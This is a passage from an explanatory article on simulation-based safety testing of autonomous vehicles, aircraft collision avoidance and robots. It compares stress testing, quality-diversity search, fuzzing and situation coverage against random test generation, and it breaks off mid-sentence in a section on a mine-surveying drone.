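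Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on the pilots' five-second delay. In one, ACAS X issued a climb instruction to the lead aircraft, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the second delay left too little time to separate them.

The search also found three-aircraft encounters in which every aircraft received an instruction to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three receive conflicting messages. The search found this weakness without being directed toward it, though the development team already knew about the problem and was working on it.

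With the same computing time on the same laptop, tree search also found paths with higher rewards than random generation did, and it found near mid-air collisions in more of the 100 encounters.

Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose disturbances, found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and did so more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. In one failure, a predicted arc continued about three nautical miles past where it should have ended.

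### Keeping the worst run in each cell

The search of ACAS XU found one dangerous type of encounter and then produced many variations of it. Quality-diversity search explores more widely. Developers choose a few features of a test and divide each into ranges, and the combinations of ranges form the cells of a map. The program stores the most dangerous run found for each cell and makes new tests by altering any of these runs, even ones in which nothing went wrong. DeepHyperion, a test generator for neural networks, uses this kind of search.

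Suppose the courier's developers use a three-by-three map of light level and speed. The score is the robustness of the 2-metre rule, so a lower score is worse. The map starts with a slow run in daylight, which scores 3.0, and a medium-speed run at dusk, which scores 1.2.

| Step | Stored run and change | Cell of the new run | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dusk, medium speed: make it darker | Dark, medium | 0.6 | The cell is empty, so the program stores the run |
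| 2 | Dark, medium speed: pedestrian steps out later | Dark, medium | −0.3 | The run replaces the one that scored 0.6 |
| 3 | Dark, medium speed: pedestrian walks faster | Dark, medium | −0.1 | The program discards the run |

The map now looks like this:

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.0 | Empty | Empty |
| Dusk | Empty | 1.2 | Empty |
| Dark | Empty | −0.3 | Empty |

The run in step 3 broke the rule, but the program discarded it because the cell already held a worse failure. Discarding it is useful if both failures have the same cause. But if the faster pedestrian exposed a different fault, the map doesn't show it, so developers should keep a separate record of every failure.

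The cells are like the boxes in situation coverage, and three of the nine are full. A full cell with a positive score means only that the search has not yet found a failure there. The map separates runs only by its chosen features. Snow is not one of them, so a run on a snowy road would compete for the same cell as one on a dry road.

### Fuzzing

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few inputs, makes small random changes to them, and runs the results. If a test reaches a part of the program that no earlier test reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection it will alter next, whether or not the test is dangerous. A checker looks for failures in every run.

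The five-line *target_speed* program lowers the courier's speed if the road is wet or icy. A fuzzer that measures statement coverage starts with a dry road. Changing *wet* to true makes the program run the line that lowers the speed, so the fuzzer keeps that test. Changing *icy* to true on the original dry road runs the same line, so the fuzzer discards that test. The checker could still catch a wrong speed in that run, but the fuzzer won't build later tests from an icy road that isn't wet. If the dangerous case needs ice plus something else, the fuzzer is less likely to reach it.

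In driving software that relies on neural networks, code coverage stops rising after a few tests and can no longer guide the fuzzer. Developers can use another measure, such as the number of situation boxes filled during a run, but the fuzzer will then explore only the differences that the measure counts.

### Predicting a run instead of simulating it

A surrogate model is a fast program that predicts the result of a slow simulation. Engineers train it on runs they have already done, and can then use it to predict thousands of others in the time it would take to simulate one. Yildiz and colleagues mention DSAGE, which trains such a model to predict an agent's behaviour so that generating test environments takes less computation.

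They also describe GUARD, which separates the range of possible tests into regions without first dividing it into boxes. It uses Gaussian processes to predict a value for an untried test and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. It combines these predictions with level-set estimation, which finds the boundary where a value crosses a threshold.

As a simple example, suppose the courier's developers vary the distance at which a pedestrian steps out, and have simulated a few distances. For each untried distance, the model predicts the robustness, μ, and its uncertainty, σ. The developers call a distance safe if μ − 2σ is above 0 and failing if μ + 2σ is below 0.

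| Distance | μ | σ | Range from μ − 2σ to μ + 2σ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Safe |
| 25 m | 0.4 | 0.9 | −1.4 to 2.2 | Undecided |
| 15 m | −2.0 | 0.6 | −3.2 to −0.8 | Failing |

The next simulation should be at 25 metres, where the result is in doubt. The program adds that result to the model, updates its predictions, and looks for the next distance where the outcome is uncertain. Because it runs few simulations at distances where the outcome is already clear, it can map the boundary between safe and failing tests with far fewer simulations than a fine grid would need.

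However, the verdicts are predictions. A Gaussian process usually assumes that similar tests have similar results, much like the uniformity hypothesis behind situation coverage. If the courier's software had a fault that appeared only between 38 and 39 metres, and no simulation had tested that range, the model could classify the whole area as safe. Yildiz and colleagues also warn that coverage methods such as GUARD often depend on a particular simulator or an explicit model of the environment, which makes them harder to transfer to another system.

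### One failure counted many times

If a search reports 500 crashes, they may all come from one fault. The tail approaches in the ACAS XU experiment are an example. Zou and colleagues suggested grouping similar encounters automatically to find whole regions of danger, but in the experiment they examined the high-scoring encounters by hand. Lee and colleagues also grouped the two-aircraft failures by hand.

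Lee and colleagues extended their method to look for encounters in which one collision-avoidance system fails and another does not. The program runs both systems in parallel, rewarding a failure in the first and penalising one in the second. They searched 2,700 starting encounters with each system in the first role and kept the ten highest-reward runs from each search.

| System that should fail | System that should not | Runs with a near mid-air collision | Starting encounters they came from |
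|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The search found 39 per cent more failures in TCAS than in ACAS X when counted by runs, and more than twice as many when counted by starting encounters. The second count is probably closer to the number of distinct problems, since several runs from one starting encounter may differ only in a slight turn. It is still inexact, because two starting encounters can expose the same fault and one can expose two different faults.

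Quality-diversity search reduces repetition among the tests it stores, and some researchers want a coverage criterion to guide search partly to avoid repetition. But engineers can't use a map or criterion to determine whether two crashes have the same cause unless its categories happen to match the faults, so they still have to examine the software.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Search programs can find any failure the simulator allows, however unlikely. In some of the near mid-air collisions that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot first did the opposite of what the system had instructed, or an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. The researchers considered these cases extremely unlikely. The sudden manoeuvres would be even rarer in reality than their model suggested, because the simulator left out the earlier traffic alerts that would have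 warned the pilots.

Rewarding likely failures therefore helps only to the extent that the probabilities are accurate. For example, the courier's developers might model a pedestrian's movement in each second as independent of the movement before it. The search could then treat a sequence of small movements as likely because each one is common, even though no real person would make them in that order.

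For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries about testing autonomous vehicles. One said that dangerous scenarios created by optimisation or AI can become unrealistic or unrepresentative of actual driving. Another said that realism is especially hard to judge in simulated camera images and laser scans. None of the nine reported an established way to decide when scenarios are realistic enough. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven participants through existing contacts, but the interviews suggest that the problem has persisted since the early experiments.

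A realistic crash may still be unavoidable. Suppose the courier is travelling at 14 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs

(14 × 0.5) + 14² / (2 × 7) = 21 metres

to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the courier cannot stop in time, however good its braking software is. Developers could discard every such test, but that might hide a different fault. The courier perhaps should not have passed a parked van at that speed when someone could have been standing behind it.

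Running two systems side by side gives some evidence of whether a collision was avoidable. If TCAS avoids a collision that ACAS X does not, the developers cannot easily dismiss it as unavoidable. The comparison is imperfect because the two simulations can have different disturbances once the systems behave differently. In one case, the researchers also doubted whether the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

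### Failures that do not happen twice

A flaky test passes on one run and fails on the next, although nobody has changed it. A simulator may be flaky because several programs run at once and their messages arrive in a different order each time. Deliberate randomness, such as simulated sensor noise, has a similar effect if the search does not control it.

This can misdirect a search. Suppose a population contains 200 encounters, and each leads to a collision in 5 per cent of runs. If the program runs each encounter once, about ten will end in a collision. The program will breed new encounters from those ten, although they are no more dangerous than the other 190.

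Repeating each encounter makes its estimated collision rate more accurate. With 100 runs per encounter, as in the ACAS XU experiment, the estimate for an encounter with a true collision rate of 5 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish this encounter from a tail approach, where most runs end in a collision, but it requires 100 times as many simulations as running each encounter once.

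Controlling the seeds, as Lee and colleagues did, lets developers replay a failure exactly if every random process in the simulator depends on those seeds. They can also rerun the same encounter after changing the software, which makes faults easier to fix.

Seeds are less useful once testing involves real hardware. One participant in the study by Song and colleagues described critical failures that appear only occasionally and are hard to reproduce even under identical conditions. Investigating them often involves test teams, the engineers responsible for the system and outside suppliers. Other participants described unstable software or hardware that interrupts tests and forces repeated restarts. Nobody in the study had an effective general solution for failures that cannot be reproduced.

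## Whether automated search needs a coverage criterion

The searches that found near mid-air collisions in ACAS X and a four-drone incident in ORCA-3D were guided by distance, simplicity and probability, and did not measure coverage. But Alexander and colleagues argued in 2015 that automated tests of robots need a coverage criterion. They claimed that a search needs something to measure, that nobody knows in advance which situations are difficult, that testers who describe the world are less likely to repeat the designers' mistakes, and that random generators neglect some situations. Some of these claims support other methods equally well.

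### Something to aim at

A search program compares tests and keeps the better ones, so it needs a number to rank them by. Alexander and colleagues point out that without one, testers can only generate tests at random or try every possible test. Situation coverage provides such a number. If the courier robot has already met a bicycle at a T-junction but never at a crossroads, a test with a bicycle at a crossroads scores higher.

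But the courier's closest distance to a pedestrian is also a number, and a search can try to reduce it without counting any boxes. Alexander himself helped develop a search of this kind, called SASSI. *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) describes it as a method for testing industrial robots that work alongside people. Its developers presented SASSI as a situation coverage method, but in their experiments a measure of the safety problems encountered guided the search.

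Proma and Alexander think developers will struggle to use the results of any search that rewards severe failures as evidence that they tested thoroughly. Suppose a search runs 10,000 tests of the courier, and most of them involve pedestrians stepping out at dusk because early tests of that kind came closest to causing harm. The developers would learn a lot about that situation, but they would need a coverage count to know how much else the search tried. They could make that count after the search finished, so this is a reason to measure coverage but not necessarily to guide the search by it.

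Meeting a coverage criterion may depend on automated search more than search depends on having a criterion. A criterion can easily require the courier to react to an HGV at a crossroads, but it is hard to write a program that reliably produces this encounter, because the courier chooses its own speed and route. Alexander and colleagues expect testers to resort to evolutionary search to find arrangements that produce it.

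### Nobody knows where the faults are

Testers could instead define what makes a situation difficult, for example by counting the junctions between the courier and its destination, and search for situations with high scores. Alexander and colleagues reply that testers do not always know what is difficult, and that if they could measure difficulty perfectly, they would already know roughly where all the faults were. Alexander and colleagues therefore want variety to be a goal in itself when tests are chosen.

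This is a good argument against scores based on a test's set-up. The courier might pass ten junctions safely on a dry day and fail at the only junction with snow. But it is weaker against scores based on what happens during the run. In the ACAS XU experiment, nobody had specified that slow approaches from behind were dangerous. The program found them because the drones came close together.

Scores based on outcomes have a different weakness. They can guide a search only if tests that nearly fail score worse than tests that are nowhere near failing. Suppose the courier passes 30 metres from the crowd of children whenever it stays on the road, whether the verge is covered in grass or snow. Tests with snow then score the same as tests with grass, so the score does not steer the search towards snow. The distance falls only if the courier also leaves the road, so the program has to find the combination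 of snow and the pile-up by chance. A program designed to vary its tests would try snow because no earlier test had included it.

Tests can be varied without a list of categories to cover. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) presents a generator of driving tests that starts with adaptive random testing, which spreads tests evenly over the range of possible inputs. The rationale is that failures often cluster in strips or blocks of that range, and purely random tests can miss a cluster because their placement doesn't depend on where earlier tests fell.

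In a simple form of the method, the program draws several random candidates and runs the one farthest from any test it has already run. Suppose the courier's developers have made a pedestrian step out at distances of 12, 15 and 40 metres, and the program draws 14, 28 and 43. These are 1, 12 and 3 metres from the nearest earlier test, so it runs 28. These comparisons take time, and Gay, Staats and colleagues, in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, cite evidence that ordinary random testing is often better at finding faults once that time is counted.

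Coverage also suffers when testers do not know what is difficult, because they cannot tell which features need boxes. Alexander and colleagues accept that unlimited variety would take unlimited effort and that developers have to justify the boxes they choose. Their argument therefore supports adding variety to a search for danger more than it supports replacing that search. Quality-diversity search already combines variety with a search for danger by keeping the most dangerous run in each cell of a map.

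### Describing the world instead of the tests

Alexander and colleagues also hope that testers who list features of the world and let a program combine them are less likely to repeat the designers' mistakes than testers who write each test by hand. Hawkins and Alexander add that making the list may help testers think of more cases, much as writing a requirement in formal language exposes its ambiguities.

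Proma and Alexander give an example that shows both the promise and the limits of this approach. Two people carry a large sheet of glass along a hallway, and a courier robot comes the other way. The robot detects the people but not the glass, mistakes the space between them for a gap, and drives into the glass. A tester who had listed only "people" and "number of people" would get plenty of tests with two people in a hallway, but none with glass. The tests would also omit snow if the tester left it off the list.

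The advantage of listing features does not depend on coverage either. Random generation and a search for dangerous situations also require a list of things to put on the map. If such a list helps testers escape the designers' assumptions, it does so however the program chooses its tests.

### What a random generator neglects

Every random generator produces some situations more often than others. The more complicated the generator, the more situations it produces only when several unlikely choices coincide. Suppose a map generator independently puts snow on one map in 20, a pile-up on one in 50 and a crowd beside the road on one in 10. All three then appear together on one map in 10,000.

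Alexander and colleagues consider the objection that situations the generator rarely produces are probably rare in life too, especially if its probabilities come from real traffic. They agree, but they expect those probabilities to be at least slightly wrong, so some situations will be more common in life than in the generator's output. Developers therefore need a margin. If they want to ignore situations less likely than one in a million, they might ignore only those with an estimated probability below one in 100 million. Developers are also unlikely to be able to run as many detailed simulations as their statistics require.

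Rare situations also occur more often in large fleets. If 10,000 couriers each make 20 trips a day, a situation that arises once in a million trips will occur about once every five days.

Sifakis goes further, arguing that random testing cannot provide sufficient evidence about autonomous vehicles, even over a very large number of simulated miles, because the number of possible scenarios is enormous. Manufacturers often cite total simulated miles, but the total doesn't show which roads, traffic and weather the vehicle encountered. He thinks developers need to measure coverage, but that nobody can yet define simple and relevant criteria for these vehicles like those engineers use for software and hardware.

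His objection applies better to some claims than to others. A million random runs that include situations about as often as they occur in reality can support a claim about how often a vehicle crashes overall. But they may contain almost no evidence about a particular rare situation, and so may miss a fault that appears only there.

### Six hundred runs and sixty boxes

A calculation shows when this matters. Suppose the courier has a fault that appears in only one of the 60 combinations of junction and road user, and causes a crash in only 10 per cent of runs of that combination. The developers can do at most 600 runs.

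If they spread the runs evenly, ten go to the faulty box. Each has a 90 per cent chance of passing, so the probability of at least one crash is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

A random generator that is equally likely to choose any box has a 1/60 chance of choosing the faulty one, and the run then has a 1/10 chance of ending in a crash. That makes 1/600 for each run, so the probability of at least one crash is

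1 − (1 − 1/600)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Coverage adds only two percentage points. But if the random generator reaches the faulty box just once in 2,000 runs, the chance of a crash in each run is 1/20,000, and the probability becomes

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 3 per cent.

This generator would need about 21,000 runs to match the 65 per cent. When Tahir and Alexander tested a car in the CARLA simulator, 20 runs took almost half an hour. At that speed, 600 runs take about 15 hours and 21,000 take about 22 days.

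A biased generator can also happen to favour the faulty box. If it sends one run in five there, it is almost certain to find the fault, while spreading runs evenly still gives a 65 per cent chance. The table also includes a mixed plan, with 300 runs spread evenly and 300 chosen at random.

| How often the random generator reaches the faulty box | Even coverage | Random generation | Half of each |
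|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 5 | 65% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 run in 60 | 65% | 63% | 64% |
| 1 run in 2,000 | 65% | 3% | 42% |

Spreading the runs evenly therefore protects developers who do not know which box contains the fault, but it tests harmless boxes as often as dangerous ones. The mixed plan offers less of this protection but a better chance of finding faults in common situations.

Simply visiting every box once takes 60 runs if the developers can choose the boxes. With a generator that picks boxes uniformly at random, it takes an average of

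60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/60) ≈ 281 runs.

If the generator is uneven, its rarest box largely determines how long this takes. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) therefore measures random tests by *p*_min, the probability that one test exercises the least likely element of the criterion. To reach that element at least once with probability *q*, testers need

*N* ≥ ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*_min)

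tests. For a probability of 95 per cent, that means 179 runs if *p*_min is 1/60, and 5,990 runs if it is 1/2,000.

Developers who ran one test in each of the 60 boxes would report 100 per cent coverage but have only a 10 per cent chance of seeing the crash.

The calculation also assumes that the fault lies entirely within one box. If the fault caused a crash in 10 per cent of runs in every box, 44 runs would find it with 99 per cent probability, however the developers chose them. Coverage can make a large difference only for faults confined to a few situations that the random generator seldom produces.

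### Seven faults on a small road network

Three experiments have compared situation coverage with random generation by deliberately putting faults into a simulated car and checking which tests revealed them. In Hawkins and Alexander's experiment, the car searched for a target on a network of straight roads, T-junctions and dead ends. It had to avoid parked and moving cars, stay on the road, and keep out of the opposite lane unless it had a reason to be there.

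The researchers wrote 20 faults and used seven that were relatively easy to trigger. Two slightly displaced the points the car steered towards. Three weakened its scan for road markings. The other two affected overtaking. In one, the car stopped turning towards its next steering point, and in the other, it looked for obstacles only in the direction it was already facing.

The coverage program generated 20,000 maps and ran only those that filled an empty box among the 216. It ran each of these maps seven times, once with each fault. The random program had the same amount of computing time and ran every map it generated. The researchers repeated the comparison five times.

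| Average result | Coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Boxes filled, out of 216 | about 170 | about 78 |
| Faults found by the whole set, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |

The coverage program filled more than twice as many boxes as the random one, but both found every fault. The coverage program's maps each detected slightly more faults on average, but it ran fewer maps. Multiplying maps by faults per map gives about 860 detections for the coverage program and 980 for the random one in the same computing time. Detecting the same fault repeatedly is of little use, but neither the number of distinct faults found nor the total number of detections shows a clear gain from coverage.

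Hawkins and Alexander also varied the effort, which produced sets of maps with 38 to 68 per cent coverage. Coverage accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in how many runs found a fault (*r*² = 0.17).

Coverage made the largest difference for the two overtaking faults, raising the share of runs that revealed them by 16 percentage points. For the other five faults, the difference was between 3 and 6 points. The researchers think the difference was larger for overtaking because one of their three measures was the distance from the car's start to its target. Filling the boxes for long distances required long journeys, on which the car was more likely to have to overtake.

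### A car with one camera

Tahir and Alexander used a more realistic simulator, CARLA, and a simpler situation, in which the car under test met one other vehicle at a T-junction. A neural network searched images from a dashboard camera for the other vehicle. The car estimated how close that vehicle was from how much of the image it filled, and braked if the vehicle was too close.

Each of the three faults changed one setting. The first made the car ignore another vehicle unless the network was at least 95 per cent sure of it. Another made it ignore vehicles away from the centre of the image, and the last made it wait until the other vehicle was extremely close. The researchers ran each version of the car 100 times with each method:

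| Version of the car | Crashes, random | Crashes, coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No seeded fault | 30 | 30 |
| Needs to be 95 per cent sure | 69 | 58 |
| Looks only near the centre | 54 | 51 |
| Brakes only when extremely close | 40 | 37 |

The researchers subtracted the 30 crashes that happened without a fault and counted the rest as detections. This left 39, 24 and 10 detections for random generation, and 28, 21 and 7 for coverage. They concluded that the two methods were about equally good at revealing faults. Random generation had more detections each time, but even the largest gap, 69 crashes compared with 58, could be due to chance. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends from 2 fewer crashes with random generation to 24 more.

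They thought the main benefit of coverage was more confidence in the failure rate for each of the 12 ways that the vehicles could meet, because coverage spread the runs more evenly over them. With random generation, some of these encounters had a failure rate of 100 per cent, a figure that may come from very few runs.

The runs were also spread more evenly across road conditions. The failure rate rose with the amount of water on the road, which disturbed the camera images, but did not rise as the road became more slippery. A developer could use this result because it suggests that this car mostly crashed because it failed to see the other vehicle, in which case better tyres would not help.

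The rates are still rough, because 100 runs divided among 12 encounters leave only about eight for each. A failure rate of 30 per cent estimated from eight runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The researchers warn that a random generator might test one encounter only once. If it chose uniformly, there would be about a 2 per cent chance that at least one of the 12 encounters was tested exactly once in 100 runs. Spreading the runs evenly gives more dependable rates than spreading them unevenly, but it can't make up for having few runs.

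Proma and Alexander suspected that these faults had been too easy to find, so they repeated the experiment with milder ones, expecting coverage to do better.

| Setting | Normal | Tahir and Alexander's fault | Proma and Alexander's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty needed to detect a vehicle | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Part of the image that counts, from 0 to 1 | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Distance at which the car brakes | 2.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |

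Random generation again did as well or better. With the braking fault, the coverage tests produced 27 crashes, fewer than without any fault. Proma and Alexander suggest that the car's simple software and single camera may explain this odd result. Chance could also explain it, since a count that averages 30 crashes in 100 runs typically varies by four or five from one batch to the next.

### What the experiments could have detected

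The calculation with 60 boxes explains these results fairly well. It implies that coverage should help with faults that appear only in situations the random generator rarely produces. Most of the seeded faults were not limited to such situations. A car that misplaces its steering points does so on almost every map, and a car that requires 95 per cent confidence to recognise a vehicle can miss one at any junction. Coverage helped most with the two faults that came closest to fitting the calculation's assumptions. Both appeared only during overtaking, which was less common on the random maps.

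Proma and Alexander made the faults weaker but did not confine them to fewer situations. Lowering the required certainty from 0.95 to 0.80 makes the car miss fewer vehicles, but it can still miss them in all 12 encounters. Weakening a fault this way makes it harder to find by either method. Coverage would have an advantage only if the fault were confined to a specific situation, such as a vehicle arriving from the left in dense fog.

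Such a fault would probably have gone unnoticed in the CARLA experiments. If it caused a crash in 10 per cent of runs in one of the 12 encounters, it would add less than one crash to each batch of 100 runs:

100 × 1/12 × 1/10 ≈ 0.8.

That is far smaller than the usual variation in the 30 or so crashes the car had anyway. If a fault also required one particular level of fog out of six and one particular level of friction out of six, the right combination would occur in one run in 432. A batch of 100 random runs would have about a one in five chance of including it. Tahir and Alexander's program would not have targeted the combination either, because they counted how often it had used each setting separately.

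Background crashes also affected the first experiment. About a third of the runs ended in an accident with no seeded fault. Hawkins and Alexander counted a fault as found if its code had run and the car then had an accident, even if something else caused the accident. The seven faults were also so easy to find that both programs were bound to find all of them. On average, a random map revealed a given fault 64 per cent of the time, so three maps are enough to find it with 95 per cent probability, and the random program had 218 maps.

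More importantly, all of the faults were damage to existing parts. Alexander and colleagues had predicted that situation coverage would be especially good at finding errors in the specification of the whole vehicle, such as a courier designed without any plan for snow. No experiment included such an error. The experiments also didn't compare situation coverage with a search guided by a criticality measure, so they do not show whether coverage finds failures that such a search misses.

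Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to be more useful for mature software that has fewer faults of its own and is tested in a more complicated simulated world. This is consistent with the calculation, but these experiments have not shown it, and the prediction that coverage would do better with harder faults has already failed once. A more decisive test would use a car that seldom crashes and a fault in a box that the random generator reaches once in 2,000 runs. If the calculation is right, 20 repetitions of 600 runs should find the fault about 13 times with even coverage and about once, or not at all, with random generation.

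The results still deserve some weight. Alexander proposed the measure with colleagues and took part in all three experiments, so the researchers are unlikely to have been biased against it. The experiments show that coverage brings little benefit for faults that are easy to trigger in ordinary situations.

### Tests that do the minimum

Experiments on conventional software suggest another reason for caution. Gay and colleagues used seven programs: four from aircraft displays and flight guidance, one that models a space shuttle docking, and two from a drug infusion pump. They made up to 250 faulty copies of each, with one small error per copy. They then compared tests that a model checker generated to satisfy a coverage criterion with random tests of the same total length.

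One criterion was MC/DC, a demanding one that aviation standards use. Another, observable MC/DC, also requires each condition's effect to reach something the tester checks. The table gives the median percentage of errors found when testers checked only the programs' outputs.

| Program | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same length | Generated for observable MC/DC | Random, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
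| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 97.5 | 77.4 |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 90.1 |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 2.0 |
| Infusion pump, manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 43.3 | 12.1 |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 58.3 | 15.4 |

On all four aircraft programs, tests generated for ordinary MC/DC found fewer errors than random tests did. Gay, Staats and colleagues explain in *Moving the Goalposts* that a generator tends to change only a few inputs, leave the rest at their default values, and stop once it has exercised the required piece of code. The effect of an error in that code may therefore never reach an output.

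Suppose a programmer leaves *icy* out of line 3 of the courier's *target_speed* program, so the program returns 50 on an icy road instead of 20. If a traffic jam holds the courier to 10 km/h during an icy-road test, the courier behaves normally and the test passes, even though the faulty line ran. Observable MC/DC guards against this, which probably explains why tests generated for it did better than random tests on every program.

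Situation coverage has the same weakness. Alexander and colleagues warn that a generator could achieve full coverage with undemanding tests, such as one where an HGV waits at each junction until the courier has gone. A situation also has no natural end, unlike a scenario, which testers can run to completion. Alexander and colleagues suggest adding criteria that make each test demanding. Measuring coverage during the run also helps.

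This weakness does not explain the disappointing results with simulated cars, because neither study's program built the easiest possible test for each box. Hawkins and Alexander generated maps at random and kept those that filled new boxes, and Tahir and Alexander only adjusted the probabilities of a random generator.

The docking and infusion pump programs gave the opposite result. They are the best evidence here that random generation can miss something important. Random tests found only 2 per cent of the errors in the docking program. Gay and colleagues have seen systems with bottlenecks, where only particular input sequences reach a large part of the program's behaviour. Random generation seldom produces those sequences, just as the generator in the calculation seldom reached the faulty box.

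The infusion pump programs also came with ten real faults, and coverage did less well on these. Gay and colleagues report that tests generated for coverage performed up to 93.4 per cent worse than random tests in some comparisons. They measured performance by the share of tests that failed, so the figure does not show how many of the ten faults each method found.

### Coverage as a check

Gay and colleagues also used coverage as a filter. They generated 1,000 random tests for each program and kept a subset that achieved the same coverage as the full set. For the vertical flight guidance program, subsets chosen for MC/DC found a median of 81.9 per cent of the errors, compared with 76.6 per cent for purely random tests of the same length. Tests generated only to satisfy MC/DC had found 59.3 per cent. The filtered tests met the same criterion but kept the variety of the random ones.

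This supports how Alexander and colleagues propose to use situation coverage. They advise against generating tests from criteria alone, and think the measure may be most valuable as an additional check on tests that developers produce by other means. They defend the use of MC/DC in aviation on similar grounds. They consider the explicit reasons for trusting it "extremely flimsy", but accept it as one part of a larger safety effort.

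A filter can only select tests that the generator has produced. Random tests found 2 per cent of the docking program's errors, with or without filtering. The courier's developers would have the same problem if none of their random tests put an HGV at a crossroads. The coverage count would show the empty box, but they would then have to generate tests for it deliberately. Alexander and colleagues suggest several varied runs in each box, which would help those tests do more than meet the minimum for coverage.

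How far to pursue a coverage criterion depends partly on the resources each test run needs. Gay and colleagues point out that random tests take almost no effort to generate, so they are hard to improve on when they also take few resources to run. If each test needs time on a shared hardware rig, it makes more sense to run fewer tests aimed at a demanding criterion.

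## From hazard analysis and coverage to a safety claim

A developer who wants to put a courier robot on public roads usually has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hazard analysis and simulated testing can each supply part of the evidence. A few projects have combined the two, using the analysts' list of hazards to decide what to test for and the test results to find hazards missing from the list.

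### A welding robot without its cage

*SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander, 2021) followed this whole process in its experiments on an industrial robot arm. In the factory task it used as an example, a worker puts a small metal assembly on a bench, and the arm carries it to a spot welder and back. The real arm works inside a cage. The researchers simulated it without the cage, using a sensor that stops the arm when someone enters its working area, called the cell.

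They began with a manual hazard analysis, using STPA rather than ESHA. STPA is a method for finding unsafe control actions. They used the results to choose five events for the simulator to detect.

| Event | Type |
|---|---|
| The arm exceeds the speed limit for the region it is in | Hazard |
| The arm moves too fast close to a person or object | Hazard |
| A collision harms the arm, the assembly or the operator | Hazard |
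| The arm moves while something obstructs the cell | Unsafe action |
| The arm stops before it reaches its target | Unsafe action |

They then split the events into components, which are simple conditions that a program can check. The second event has two components: the arm's speed is at or above a limit, and its distance from something else is at or below a limit. These components are the situation elements, and they came directly from the hazard analysis.

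Each component gets a score from 0 (false) to 1 (true), with values in between for near misses. For an event that needs both components at once, the score for a run is

maxₜ min(speed score, distance score).

If the two scores are 1.0 and 0.2 at one moment and 0.6 and 0.7 at the next, the smaller scores are 0.2 and 0.6. The run scores 0.6, the larger of these, which marks a near miss. Translating a written hazard into a formula can introduce mistakes, so the researchers tested each formula on invented records for which they knew the right answer.

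The generator varied the arm's position, the operator's position, and whether the arm's speed was restricted. To rank the runs, it multiplied the hazard scores by 10 and added the unsafe-action scores. A run with all five events therefore scored (3 × 10) + 2 = 32.

Lesage and Alexander compared six ways of choosing runs, with 1,000 runs each. One was random, two used genetic algorithms, and three used quality-diversity search. All six, including random choice, triggered all five events and covered the same 75 per cent of single component states and between 54 and 55 per cent of the states of component pairs.

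A component is always either true or false, so a single run already covers half the single states, and 75 per cent coverage means that half the components only ever appeared in one state. Some pairs of states are also impossible, such as the operator being at the bench and at the welder at the same time.

The equal results are weak evidence about which search is best, because the set-up was so hazardous that any method would find problems. Only one of the six methods found any run in which none of the five events happened. With the sensor's safety stop switched off, the lowest score in 1,000 runs was 14.64, compared with 1 for the same search with the stop on, which is some evidence that the stop works.

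### What the runs added to the hazard list

Lesage and Alexander expected a hazard to occur only if one of the unsafe actions on their list also occurred. The 6,000 runs contradicted this in two ways.

In some runs the arm moved too fast although no listed unsafe action had occurred, because neither of the two monitored actions concerned speed. The original, larger analysis included unsafe actions about speed, but only for tasks that the simulation left out, such as handing over an assembly. Even those actions would not have accounted for every case.

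In other runs, the operator collided with a stationary arm. STPA requires a diagram of who controls what, but the analysts' diagram showed no controller for the operator, so they never asked when it would be unsafe for the operator to move.

The quality-diversity search also kept one run for each combination of the highest-ranked hazard and unsafe action, which left only a few to review by hand. These runs showed that the arm could reach out of the cell and hit the operator, and that it could hit an operator at the bench without leaving the cell. The sensor responds only to people inside the cell, so it presumably offers no protection in either case.

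Each finding implies a change to the hazard analysis or the design: adding unsafe actions related to speed, including the operator in the control diagram, and protecting people just outside the cell. Some of the collisions may be artefacts, because the simulator did not model impact and recorded any contact, however gentle, as a collision.

But the simulation had only one worker, so it could not have shown a hazard that requires two workers. Somebody has to go back to the factory to look for hazards of that kind.

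### A drone in a mine

Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, applied situation coverage to a drone that surveys an underground mine. They started from a model of the drone's operational domain that covers airflow, dust, methane, moisture, machinery, crew, and the materials of the roof, walls and floor. These combine into thousands of situations. To keep the first version manageable, they counted only five features, each with two values:

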